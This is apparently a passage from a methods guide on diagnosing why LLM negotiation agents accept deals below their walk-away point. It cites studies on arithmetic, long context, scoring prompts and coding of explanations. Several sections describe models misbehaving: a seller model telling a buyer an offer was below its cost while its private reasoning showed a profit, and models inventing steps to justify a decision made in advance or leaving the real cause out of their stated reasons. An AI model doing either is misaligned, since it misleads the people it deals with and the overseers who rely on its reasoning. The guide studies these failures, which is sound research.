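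Most of these errors would raise the 53-point offer above the limit, but some would lower it. Suppose that a misreading is equally likely to land on any of the other options for the same issue. Both of the other warranty options are worth more than the 0 points for three years, while only one of the two other prices is worth more than the 22 points for $46. Two of the three other delivery times would raise the total, as would one of the two alternatives for payment and for contract length. Each of these increases is at least 3 points, enough to clear the limit. The chance of a misreading that makes the offer look acceptable is therefore about

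0.02 × (1/2 + 2/3 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2) ≈ 0.06

ignoring the rare cases with two errors. If the model accepts 53-point offers half the time, an error rate of 2% per lookup cannot be the main reason. Either its lookups are much worse during the negotiation than in the test, or something other than misreading is at work.

### How newer models do

Language models now rarely get short sums wrong. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracies of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for four open models, three of which have fewer than ten billion parameters. Bie and colleagues found that leading models from 2025 made frequent errors when adding two long numbers without writing out the steps, and most of the models already made some errors at 20 digits. But the numbers in payoff tables seldom have more than two or three digits.

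Reading a table is a more likely source of error, at least for smaller models. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, counted responses that cited a wrong table value or left out a relevant one. On a standard set of questions about tables, this happened in 6% of responses from gpt-oss-20b, 14% from Qwen3-8B and 46% from Llama 4 Scout. An instruction not to omit or miscite anything lowered Qwen3-8B's rate only to 12.5%. These rates are per response, and many of the questions involve several cells, so they can't replace the 2% in the calculation above.

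Qwen3-8B still reached the correct answer in 47% of its flawed responses. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the model read every row correctly, so the working is worth checking too.

Models that reason before answering do far better. Sinha and colleagues measured how many values a model could look up and add in one reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 values, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps are independent, Gemini's result implies a per-step accuracy of 0.8^(1/120), or about 99.8%. At that rate, Gemini would score a five-issue deal correctly about 99% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six values, which is barely enough for the supplier's table.

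Zhu and colleagues measured how accurately models computed payoffs in the PieArena negotiations themselves. GPT-5.2 was right every time, GPT-5 99.6% of the time and Grok-4 93.5%. The older GPT-4.1 was right only 5.4% of the time, yet it complied with its walk-away point 97.8% of the time. A model that scores an 80-point deal as 74 is still right to accept it if its walk-away point is below both numbers.

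Some of that compliance arises because the researchers had already screened out models that failed to walk away when no deal could benefit both sides. Even so, GPT-4.1's results show that failing a scoring test doesn't by itself explain a below-limit deal.

### Repeating the test on the transcript

A model that scores an offer correctly in a short, clean prompt may still get it wrong after twenty messages. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using a layout much like a negotiation prompt. They listed the values of 50 variables, inserted unrelated essays and then asked for the sum of three of the variables. Llama 3.1 8B got 96% right without the essays. With about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text, its accuracy fell by 59 points, although its ability to recite the material exactly fell by only 8.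 GPT-4o and Gemini still scored 100% with 30,000 tokens of filler, but the filler was blank space.

A deal is harder to score within a negotiation than within blank space because the negotiation contains other offers that resemble it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either at the end of a long prompt or in the middle, among similar problems. When the surrounding text was 64,000 tokens of worked examples, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems at the end and 8% in the middle. Three of the four newest models lost almost no accuracy in this version, but all four lost between 16 and 56 points when the surrounding problems had no solutions.

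When the models were wrong, they had often correctly answered a neighbouring problem instead. Among the five models tested first, this explained 76% of errors when the problem was in the middle and 22% when it was at the end. A model makes the same kind of mistake when it gives the score of the customer's previous offer instead of the current one. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal accuracy.

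The model's own earlier messages can also mislead it. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the conversation history, models that answered without reasoning made more mistakes on later turns, and larger models were no less affected. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were not affected. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models when a task arrived over several turns instead of all at once. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting the model's past replies recovered part of the loss on that study's maths tasks.

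Adding modules around a model may make it harder for the model to score deals. In PieArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scoring accuracy in multi-issue negotiations fell from 80% to 56.8% when Zhu and colleagues added modules that tracked the state of the talks and planned strategy.

The experimenter should therefore repeat the four questions on the transcript of the negotiation that went wrong. For each question, the experimenter copies the conversation up to the point just before the model accepted, adds the question at the end and runs the copy many times with the original settings. The questions need separate copies because answering one can help the model answer the next. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better on long prompts when it first recited the relevant facts.

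Suppose the supplier's model scores the offer correctly in 98 of 100 clean prompts but in only 70 of 100 copies of the transcript, and most of the wrong answers are 60. That was the value of the customer's previous offer, which differed only in its two-year warranty. The model may be scoring the old offer, or it may have the right terms but be reading the wrong warranty row. Its answers to the question about the terms will show which mistake it is making.

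Two more versions of the transcript can help identify the cause of the errors. The first repeats the payoff table and the latest offer just before the question. If accuracy returns to 98%, the model can still do the sum but was losing track of the table or the offer. The second removes the model's earlier commentary and keeps only the terms of each offer. If accuracy improves, this suggests that the model was relying on an earlier mistake, such as a message describing the offer as "57 points for us".

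If the model answers 53 in nearly every copy of the full transcript, it was able to score the deal when it accepted. But it may not have done so, because the added question requires a calculation that the model could have skipped when replying to the customer.

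## Asking the model to score the deal before it accepts

The third step is to ask the model for the deal's score when it decides whether to accept, so that every acceptance comes with a stated value.

1. Stop the negotiation as soon as the customer makes an offer. Save the conversation, and have the code record the five terms and the true score.
2. Ask the model privately how many points each term earns, what the total is and whether the total reaches the walk-away point. The customer sees neither the question nor the answer.
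3. Ask for the decision, accept or refuse, in a fixed format that code can read.
4. Compare the answers with the true score and with one another.

For the supplier's 53-point offer, a model that makes no mistakes lists 22, 8, 0, 14 and 9 points, adds them up to 53, notes that this is below the limit and refuses. If the model makes a mistake, the first step that differs from this sequence narrows down the cause.

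| Comparison | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|
| Stated points and the payoff table | A misread row, or the terms of another offer |
| Stated total and the sum of the stated points | An addition error |
| "Reaches the limit" and the stated total | A wrong comparison, or a limit treated as a target |
| Decision and "reaches the limit" | A willing concession, an execution slip or a misread instruction |

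### In the same reply or on a separate copy

In the simplest version, the model gives its score and then its decision in one reply. Its score is then in context when it decides, and each acceptance has exactly one matching score.

The drawback is that the model's score can influence its decision. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how an earlier answer affects a later one in 22 open-weight models. Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the model's previous turn as its answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a related question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Changing that word shifted the second answer, sometimes towards the first and sometimes away from it. A model that has just written "below the limit" might therefore refuse an offer it would otherwise have knowingly accepted, which would hide a willing concession.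 Armstrong's models answered in one word without reasoning first, so the effect may differ in a model that reasons at length.

To keep the scoring question from affecting the decision or later turns, the experimenter asks for the score in one copy of the saved conversation and the decision in another, then deletes the scoring copy. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, took the same precaution when they asked eight models to rate states such as happiness and focus after every turn of a conversation. They also tracked these states with probes, which measure a model's internal activity. A rating question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. The study didn't involve payoff scores, but it suggests that even a harmless question can alter the state in which a model writes its next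 message.

With separate copies, however, the experimenter can't match scores to decisions, because a model's replies vary from run to run, and has to compare rates instead. Suppose the model accepts the 53-point offer in 60 of 100 decision copies but scores it at 55 points or more in only 10 of 100 scoring copies. If the model scores equally well when nobody asks for a score, calculation errors can explain only about 10 of the 60 acceptances, and the other 50 need another explanation. That assumption fails if the model adds up the points only when asked, so it is worth running both versions.

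### Before or after the decision

If the model scores a deal after accepting it, the score may be given to justify the acceptance. The order of questions can affect the answers even when no decision comes between them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that reordering linked probability questions shifted the estimates from all three sources it compared, and that Claude's shifted the most.

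Asking for the score first is the better default, but the model may already have decided before it writes the score. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents evidence from models' internal activity that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, often determine their answer before they write any reasoning.

The experimenter can measure how much a decision affects the reported score by forcing the decision, as Armstrong forced the first answer. The experimenter writes "accept" into the model's turn in one set of copies and "refuse" in another, then asks both sets for the score of the same 53-point offer. If the reported scores average 53.2 after a forced refusal and 55.8 after a forced acceptance, accepting added 2.6 points. Forcing the decision matters because a model left to choose tends to accept deals it has already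 overrated.

### How much to ask, and about which offers

Asking only for the total interferes least, but it doesn't show where an error occurred. Asking for the points on each issue does, but it also leads the model through a calculation it might not have done by itself, so it will probably make fewer errors than usual.

Results from the two formats are not interchangeable. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that models gave different answers on many criteria when they received the questions together rather than separately. One solution is to assign each copy a format at random. If the model overstates the 53-point offer in 20% of the total-only copies and 4% of the issue-by-issue copies, most of its errors come from not working through the table. Telling the model to list the points before replying might then prevent most of them.

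It is better to ask the model to score every offer, including those above the limit, and to save the repeated runs for offers near the limit. Asking only about the close offers would cost less, but it would miss large errors, such as the package that an agent in the scorable-games benchmark wrongly scored at 100. If the question appears in the negotiation itself, the model could also take being asked as a hint that the offer is close to the limit. When the model scores and decides in the same reply, the experimenter should delete the scores from the conversation after each turn. Otherwise, the model may copy an old total instead of working out the new one.

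### An example with 200 offers

Suppose that over many negotiations, the supplier's model receives 200 offers below its limit. In each reply, it scores the offer and then decides whether to accept it. It accepts 30 offers, of which it scored 21 at 55 or more and the other 9 under 55.

The 21 acceptances are consistent with calculation error, since accepting would have been right if the reported scores had been right. They make up 70% of the bad acceptances (95% confidence interval roughly 52% to 83%). But little can be concluded about the cause from this percentage without knowing how the model scored the offers it refused. If it also gave 55 or more to 119 of the 170 refused offers, also 70%, its reported scores had no connection with its decisions.

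Suppose instead that it overstated only 14 of the refused offers in this way.

| | Reported 55 or more | Reported under 55 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Refused | 14 | 156 | 170 |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 5.5% | 15% |

The connection now looks strong. If the model had accepted the 35 overstated offers at the same 5.5% rate as the others, it would have accepted about 2 of them. By this estimate, errors caused about 19 of the 21 acceptances.

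The estimate assumes that the overstated offers were otherwise like the rest, which is unlikely. When an offer is just below the limit, a small error is enough to put its calculated score above the limit, and a conceding model also loses least by accepting such an offer. Suppose that 50 of the offers were worth 50 to 54 points, and that these included all 35 overstated offers and all 30 acceptances.

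| True score | Accepted when reported as 55 or more | Accepted when reported as under 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 54 | 21 of 35 (60%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Under 50 | No such offers | 0 of 150 (0%) |

The totals are the same as before, but here the errors made no visible difference. Among the offers worth 50 to 54 points, the model accepted 60% whether or not it had overstated them. The experimenter should therefore compare offers with the same true score, and ideally repeated runs of the same offer. Even if a difference remains, it doesn't prove that the error caused the acceptance, because a model that was going to accept anyway may have adjusted its sum to justify accepting. The experimenter can get stronger evidence by correcting the score and presenting the offer to the model again.

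In the other nine cases, the model accepted a deal that it had scored below 55, so an inflated total can't be the reason. But these may not all be willing concessions. Suppose that in two of them the model stated that its total "reaches the limit", and in the other seven it acknowledged that the deal fell short and accepted anyway. In the two, it may have compared the numbers wrongly or treated the limit as a rough target. The seven could be willing concessions, execution slips or misreadings of what the supplier gets if the talks fail.

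Rerunning the decision helps to separate these possibilities. The experimenter returns to the point just after the model gave its score and asks for the decision 20 more times. If the model accepts only once, the original acceptance was probably a slip or some other chance variation. If it accepts 18 times, the cause is more stable, which points to a willing concession or a misread instruction, although some slips also recur, for example when the reply format is confusing. In another copy of the conversation, the experimenter can ask what the supplier receives without a deal. An answer of 0 indicates a misread instruction, while an answer of 55 makes a willing concession more likely.

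### The unasked control group

Asking the model for a score can change its decision, because the request makes the model do a sum it might have skipped and draws attention to the limit. The 30 acceptances therefore show how the model behaves when asked for a score, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary use.

To measure the difference scoring makes, the experimenter needs a control group in which the model decides on the same 200 offers without any scoring questions. Two more groups help explain any difference. In one, the model answers a question about the offer that is unrelated to scoring, such as how many weeks delivery will take. In the other, it receives a reminder of the limit. The results might look like this.

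| What the model receives before deciding | Offers accepted, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 60 |
| An unrelated question | 58 |
| A reminder that the limit is 55 | 50 |
| The scoring questions | 30 |

The scoring questions halve the number of bad acceptances. The unrelated question has almost no effect, so merely adding a question doesn't explain the drop. The reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 5 percentage points, but with 200 offers in each group, differences of less than about 8 points could easily be due to chance. The scoring questions lower it by 10 points more than the reminder does, which suggests that working out the score has an effect of its own.

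The split of 21 to 9 therefore describes only the acceptances that remained when the model had to give a score, and the experimenter can't apply it to the 60 that occur in ordinary use. In many of the acceptances that disappeared, the model had probably skipped the sum or done it carelessly. Others may have been willing concessions that the model no longer made once it had written "below the limit".

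### Experiments that removed the scoring step

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a related comparison in the scorable-games benchmark. In the full prompt, they told each agent to reason privately in several steps: score earlier proposals, infer what the other parties want, list three candidate deals, choose one and plan the next turn. They then removed steps to see which mattered. The table shows how removing the scoring step affected agreements and wrong deals (proposals below the proposer's own limit).

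| Model | Scoring step | Games ending in agreement | Wrong deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Included | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | Removed | 14% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | Included | 45% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4 | Removed | 81% | 1.4% |

The GPT-3.5 prompts included all the other steps, while the GPT-4 prompts left out the list of candidates.

GPT-3.5 made more wrong deals without the scoring step, as one would expect if it had been miscalculating, but the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from about 500 proposals across 20 games. The increase of 5 points would be borderline significant even if the proposals were independent, and they aren't, because agents often repeat themselves within a game. Removing other steps also raised the rate by at least as much. It rose to 27% without the step on the other parties' preferences, which involves no arithmetic, and to 26% without the list of candidates. The scoring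 step may have helped simply by making the agent reason for longer.

GPT-4 made so few wrong deals that the scoring step could hardly reduce them. But removing the step raised the number of games that ended in agreement from 9 in 20 to about 16 in 20. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. A list of past scores may have kept the agents focused on their own points rather than on what the others would accept, although the experiment didn't test this explanation. Scoring questions can affect how a model negotiates without changing its rate of bad deals, so the comparison with the control group should cover good deals as well.

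Abdelnabi and colleagues' prompt without the scoring step still told agents to match each option with its points and add them up, so agents were still being asked to score deals. The step itself covered deals already in the conversation, not the one the agent was about to propose. The runs without any reasoning steps are a better control. GPT-4's rate of wrong deals was 3.6% without any steps and 0% with all of them, and GPT-3.5's was 22% and 19%. These differences are in the expected direction, but they don't isolate the effect of scoring.

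Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four steps (scoring past deals, inferring preferences, listing candidates and planning) on GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B. They wrote their own prompts because the original study had not published the versions with steps removed. In the same comparison where GPT-4's agreement rate rose from 45% to 81%, GPT-4o mini's fell from 60% to 55% and Qwen's stayed at 90%.

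The best combination of steps also depended on the model. Besides choosing a deal, GPT-4 did best with only the steps on preferences and planning. With none of the four steps, it reached agreement in just 25% of games, while GPT-4o mini had its best result, 65%. Qwen reached agreement in 80% to 95% of games whatever the combination.

Averaging over the eight pairs of prompts that differ only in the scoring step gives a steadier estimate. GPT-4o mini reached agreement in 43% of games with the step and 52% without it, and Qwen in 88% with it and 86% without it. With 160 games behind each figure, neither difference is clearly more than chance. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues reported only agreement rates for these runs, so it is unknown whether the step prevented wrong deals. The rates still show that an effect of the scoring question on one model may not carry over to another, so each model needs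 its own control group.

### Stating a trade before making an offer

Making a model write out its reasoning may improve how its offers look more than the offers themselves. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), two agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some runs, before every offer, each agent had to state what it would concede, what it wanted in return and the exact exchange it was proposing. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations in each condition.

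The individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Cosentino and colleagues measured efficiency as the distance to the nearest deal that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off, so a lower figure is better. When both agents knew the other's priorities, the distance was 0.053 without the stated trades and 0.058 with them. When neither knew, it was 0.084 without them and 0.095 with them. These differences are within the noise. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20% among the informed agents and stayed at 5% among the uninformed ones. With 100 negotiations in each group, even that rise could be due to chance.

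In a related experiment, sellers that received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities often described them correctly in their reasoning, but did not get better deals. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, the sellers averaged 0.402 with the list and 0.446 without it. A model can evidently state something correctly and still fail to use it, so a model that writes "53, below the limit" may still accept the deal.

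The experiment doesn't show whether stated trades prevent below-limit deals, because no such deal could occur. Cosentino and colleagues set each agent's walk-away point at the value of its worst possible contract and required every deal to beat it.

### When the model bends its sum to fit the decision

One objection to this procedure is that the model may decide to accept first and then adjust its sum to justify the deal, which would make the wrong score a result of the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there. In a negotiation, the walk-away point could act as the hint did. A model inclined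 to accept the 53-point offer could credit delivery with 12 points instead of 8, reach 57 and leave a record that looks the same as one from a misread row.

A separate copy of the model can check the score using only the payoff table and the five terms, without seeing the dialogue. It has no deal to justify and no walk-away point to reach, so nothing in its prompt favours 57 over 53. If it also gives 57, an ordinary misreading is the more likely explanation.

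The copy should work out the score from scratch instead of checking the negotiating model's sum. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same errors either into a model's own reply or into the user's message, using tasks that included very simple sums. On average, 14 models not trained for extended reasoning corrected an error 64.5% less often when it was in their own reply. This suggests that a model that has already called an offer "57 points for us" may not notice if that figure is wrong. But presenting the error as someone else's helped much less with mistakes the models had made naturally. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those, perhaps because a model that makes a mistake often lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

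Evidence for the benefit of a fresh conversation is also modest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and second reviews in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly different from the fresh session. The main reason to use a clean copy here is to remove the dialogue and the limit, since it won't necessarily be better at finding errors.

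Suppose the clean copies score the offer at 53 almost every time, while the model in the negotiation keeps giving 57. Then something in the negotiation is causing the error. It could be an inclination to accept, but the model could also be confusing the offer with an earlier one. The upward direction of the error doesn't settle which, since most misreadings of this offer raise its score.

Changing the limit can separate the two explanations. The experimenter copies the full transcript, replaces the 55 with 50 or 60 wherever it appears as the limit or the payoff for no agreement, and asks for the score again. The payoff table and the offer stay the same.

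| Walk-away point in the copy | Score if the model misreads the delivery row | Score if the model bends its sum to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57 | 53 |
| 55 | 57 | 55 or more |
| 60 | 57 | 60 or more |

If the model misread the deal, its score stays at 57 whatever the limit is. If it is adjusting the sum to reach the limit, the score rises as the limit rises, and the model has no need to adjust it when the limit is 50, because 53 is already enough. The experimenter would run each version many times and look for a shift in the average score.

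When a model's inclination to accept a deal distorts its calculation of the score, the error is hard to classify. The reported score is wrong, as in a calculation error, but the inclination to agree came first, as in a willing concession. These cases are best recorded separately, because better arithmetic may not prevent them. Giving the model the correct score would prevent the distortion, but the model could still accept the deal.

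## Comparing the model's explanation with its decision

Asking for a score can change the model's decision, but in many negotiation set-ups the model already writes a private explanation with each action. The fourth step is to sort the bad acceptances by what the model wrote in its explanation. This needs no extra runs, so it also works on old transcripts.

A model's message to the other side can contradict its private explanation, so the message can't be used in place of the explanation. Erdogan and colleagues published a negotiation in which Claude Sonnet 5 played a seller whose cost was 22.4. It told the buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, but in its private explanation for the same turn, it calculated that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6.

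### Five kinds of explanation

The table gives a hypothetical explanation of each kind for accepting the supplier's 53-point offer.

| What the model wrote | Example | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong value | "22 + 12 + 0 + 14 + 9 = 57, so this clears our minimum." | Calculation error |
| The right value and a reason for yielding | "At 53 this is worse for us than no deal, but refusing would sour the relationship." | Willing concession |
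| The right value and a decision to refuse | "53 is below 55, so I should reject." | Execution slip |
| The right value and a new reading of the limit | "We were aiming for 55, and 53 is close enough." | Misread instruction |
| No value | "The customer has moved a long way, and these terms are fair." | Unknown |

The coder also counts an implied value, such as "this meets our minimum", as a wrong value. If the model corrects itself, as in "57, no, 53", the coder records the final figure and notes the earlier one. An explanation such as "That comes to 53. Accept." fits none of the five categories because it contains neither a reason for yielding nor a refusal, so the coder puts it in a separate group for unclear cases.

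The hardest distinction is between a misread limit and a concession. When a model writes "after all this time, 50 is an acceptable minimum", the explanation often doesn't show whether the model knows that the supplier would still receive 55 without a deal. The coder should record only that the model changed the limit, and use the question about what the supplier receives without a deal to determine the cause.

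The numbers in an explanation may also contradict one another. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that made an error in a written step, never corrected it, and still reached the right answer. In the supplier's case, the model might write "22 + 12 + 0 + 14 + 9 = 53", although the points add up to 57. The model compares the stated total with the limit, so that total should determine the category. The coder can log the wrong delivery points separately.

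### Coding without knowing the outcome

Coders who know that the model accepted a 53-point deal may read a concession into a vague phrase like "this works for us". To avoid this, the experimenter hides the model's action, the true score and the experimental condition from them, and mixes in explanations from refusals and from offers above the limit. For each explanation, the coders record which action, if any, the model argues for and any reason it gives for taking less than the limit.

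A program compares the stated points with the payoff table and the stated total with the sum of those points. It then combines the results with the coders' answers and the logged action. It identifies an execution slip when the coders marked "refuse" but the log contains "accept", so nobody has to judge directly whether one occurred.

Two people should code every explanation independently. Suppose they agree on 86 of 100 texts. If both of them find a reason for yielding in 50% of the texts, a changed limit in 20% and neither in 30%, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 38% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is then

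κ = (0.86 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.77

where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It is also worth looking at where the coders disagree. If 12 of the 14 disagreements are between a reason for yielding and a changed limit, the coding can't reliably separate those two, however good the overall figure looks.

Language models can also do the coding, with the same precautions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare pairs of responses from a model, one written normally and one written while the researchers altered its internal activity. The researchers showed the judges each pair twice, in opposite orders, to check whether the order affected the label. But they also told the judges which decision they had pushed the model towards, which a blind design would withhold.

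Suppose the coders now sort the 60 below-limit offers that the supplier's model accepted when nobody asked it for a score.

| Explanation | Acceptances |
|---|---|
| Wrong value | 21 |
| Right value and a reason for yielding | 9 |
| Right value and a decision to refuse | 6 |
| Right value and a new reading of the limit | 6 |
| No value | 18 |

If the explanations are accurate, 21 of the 60 acceptances (35%) came from calculation errors. Another 18 explanations do not give a value, and if those acceptances also came from errors, the share would be 65%. The share of willing concessions likewise ranges from 15% to 45%. Excluding the 18 would give 50% for errors and 21% for willing concessions, but this assumes that the 18 resemble the rest. They may well differ, since a model that skipped the calculation has no value to report.

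Inferring the cause from the loss alone is even riskier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* labels 138 loss-making outcomes as miscalculations of revenue or cost, but notes that failed checks or noncompliance could also produce such deals.

### Accepting an offer and writing "reject"

Erdogan and colleagues found 13 bad acceptances that would have looked like weakness or poor arithmetic if they had only counted outcomes. In their bargaining game, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of a single item. The seller has a private cost and the buyer a private value. If they trade, the seller earns the price minus the cost and the buyer earns the value minus the price. If they don't, both earn 0, so either side can tell whether an offer is acceptable with one subtraction.

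The researchers used 15 pairs of costs and values, all of which allowed both sides to profit from a trade. They ran each pair with each side starting and with limits of two, four and six messages, which makes 90 negotiations for each model and information condition. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5 negotiating with another copy of itself.

| What each agent knew | Attempts to accept a loss | Share of 90 negotiations |
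|---|---|---|
| Only its own cost or value | 8 | 8.9% |
| Also that a mutually profitable price existed | 5 | 5.6% |
| Both the cost and the value | 0 | 0% |

A safeguard in the game blocked all 13 of these acceptances, so both sides received 0. In 11 cases, the model's explanation contradicted its decision by recommending rejection. In the other two, it wrongly described the offer as profitable. Most of the explanations therefore did not justify accepting through either a miscalculation or a willing concession. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of contradictions runs from about 58% to 96%, and it would be wider if several cases came from the same pair of values.

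The percentages are shares of all negotiations, including those in which nobody made a loss-making offer. A seller that knows the buyer's value has little reason to ask for more than that, so full information may have removed the loss-making offers rather than improved the model's decisions. The experimenter could check this by dividing the number of loss-making offers accepted by the number made.

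The reply format makes the 11 contradictions harder to interpret. The prompt asked for the decision first, then the price, the public message and finally the reasoning. Language models write their output in order, so a model that followed this format had already written "accept" when it began to explain its decision. The researchers also set the models to low reasoning effort.

This may explain the earlier example of the buyer that accepted a price of 55 and then wrote "reject instead". The buyer began its explanation with "55 gives positive surplus" and calculated the loss only afterwards. It may have assumed without checking that 55 was profitable, and found the error when it could no longer change its decision. If so, the acceptance resulted from a calculation error, not an execution slip in the strict sense.

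The same could be true of the seller that called 25 "below my cost", since it also wrote its public message before its explanation. The apparent bluff may have been a mistake, and Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't show intent to deceive. Two turns later, the seller refused a final offer of 26 on the same grounds and gave up a profit of 3.6.

Putting the explanation field before the decision field would test whether the contradictions arise because the model calculates too late. If they disappear, that was the cause. If the model still writes "reject" and then accepts, they are execution slips. Either way, an explanation that comes first is more useful to a coder because it could have influenced the decision.

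### Checking offers against the model's own notes

A program can also compare what a model offers with what it has privately called acceptable. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) did this for an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models represented a landlord and a tenant and negotiated one or two issues, such as the rent and the length of the lease. Before each message, the model wrote a private note that ended with an acceptable offer for each issue. If it then offered terms worse for itself than those in the note, the researchers counted a breach of "internal faithfulness".

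A score of 1 means that a model's offers never gave away more than it had just written that it would accept. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.91 when they negotiated with copies of themselves, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tied for the highest score, and between 0.83 and 0.90 against other models. So roughly one offer in ten, and for some models one in five, went past the model's own stated limit.

None of these breaches was a deal worse than no agreement, because reaching no agreement was worth zero and no option in the published payoff tables was worth less. The score also can't show whether a model conceded or lost track of its own note.

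When a deal covers several issues, checking each one against a separate limit can flag acceptable packages as breaches and miss real breaches. Suppose the supplier's model notes that it would accept $46, delivery in six weeks, a two-year warranty, payment in 60 days and a two-year contract, which is worth 22 + 12 + 7 + 14 + 9 = 64 points. It then proposes a price of $50 in exchange for delivery in four weeks. This package is worth 34 + 8 + 7 + 14 + 9 = 72 points, but the check would count it as a breach because the delivery time is worse for the supplier than the one in the note.

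The opposite can happen when the note lists the worst option the model would accept on each issue. The model might accept $46, four weeks, a three-year warranty, 60 days or a two-year contract if the other terms are good. An offer that combines all five passes the check, even though it is the 53-point deal.

A model can also lower its limits without failing the check. Davidson and colleagues' models wrote each note without seeing their earlier ones, so a model could accept less each turn and still match its latest note. For a multi-issue negotiation, it is better to have the model write down the minimum total score it would accept. The code can then compare each offer's true score with that minimum, and the minimum with the original 55.

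### The knowing–doing gap

Outside negotiation, researchers have described models that calculate the right action and then take another. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this "knowing–doing gap" in Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024. The model played 64 games of 50 steps each. At every step it pressed one of several coloured buttons. Each button gave random rewards around a different average, which the model did not know.

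The researchers told the model to follow a standard rule called UCB ("upper confidence bound"), under which the player always presses the button with the highest value. Each button's value is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses it. An untried button has an infinite value, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

Schmied and colleagues scored the model's knowledge by extracting the values from its written working and checking whether the highest one belonged to the right button, even if the values weren't exact. They scored its action as optimal if it pressed the button with the highest true value, and as greedy if the button it pressed was only the best of those it had already tried.

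The model's working identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, the model still took the greedy action in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 89% for correct working and 64% for greedy actions.

The paper's example suggests that part of this gap comes from contradictions within the explanation. The model gave the blue button a value of 1.17, the green one 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest value, although the untried buttons' values were higher, and pressed green in line with that conclusion.

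The supplier's equivalent is the calculation error in which the model scores the offer at 53 and then writes that 53 meets the limit. A coder who looked only at the score and the action would mistake this error for a willing concession. Coders should therefore record the stated score, the stated conclusion and the action separately. A single example doesn't show how many of the greedy actions resulted from this kind of error.

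### Whether the written reason is the real one

The coding scheme assumes that a model's explanation reflects what produced its decision, but explanations often leave out the cause. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned hints they had used only 25% to 39% of the time. If models mentioned a customer's appeal to goodwill at the same rate, the nine stated concessions among the supplier's 60 acceptances could represent 23 to 36 actual concessions. These figures are only illustrative, because a hint in a test question is different from pressure in a negotiation. But they suggest that a count of stated concessions is more likely to be too low than too high.

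An explanation that omits an influence on the decision isn't necessarily misleading. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a model may leave out an influence because it has too little room to write. Erdogan and colleagues' prompt asked for only a brief rationale. Running some negotiations with room for a longer one would show whether the model gives more reasons.

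A model can also write a plausible argument that did not produce its decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied how two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decided whether to use an external tool. A probe of the models' internal activity predicted the decision before they wrote any reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.9 for both models on each of two sets of tasks.

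The researchers then altered that activity to push the models towards the opposite decision. With reasoning switched on, the strongest push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the direction. The written reasoning often defended the new choice. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under the push it argued for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. A coder reading that text would find Qwen's stated reason but not the push that changed its decision.

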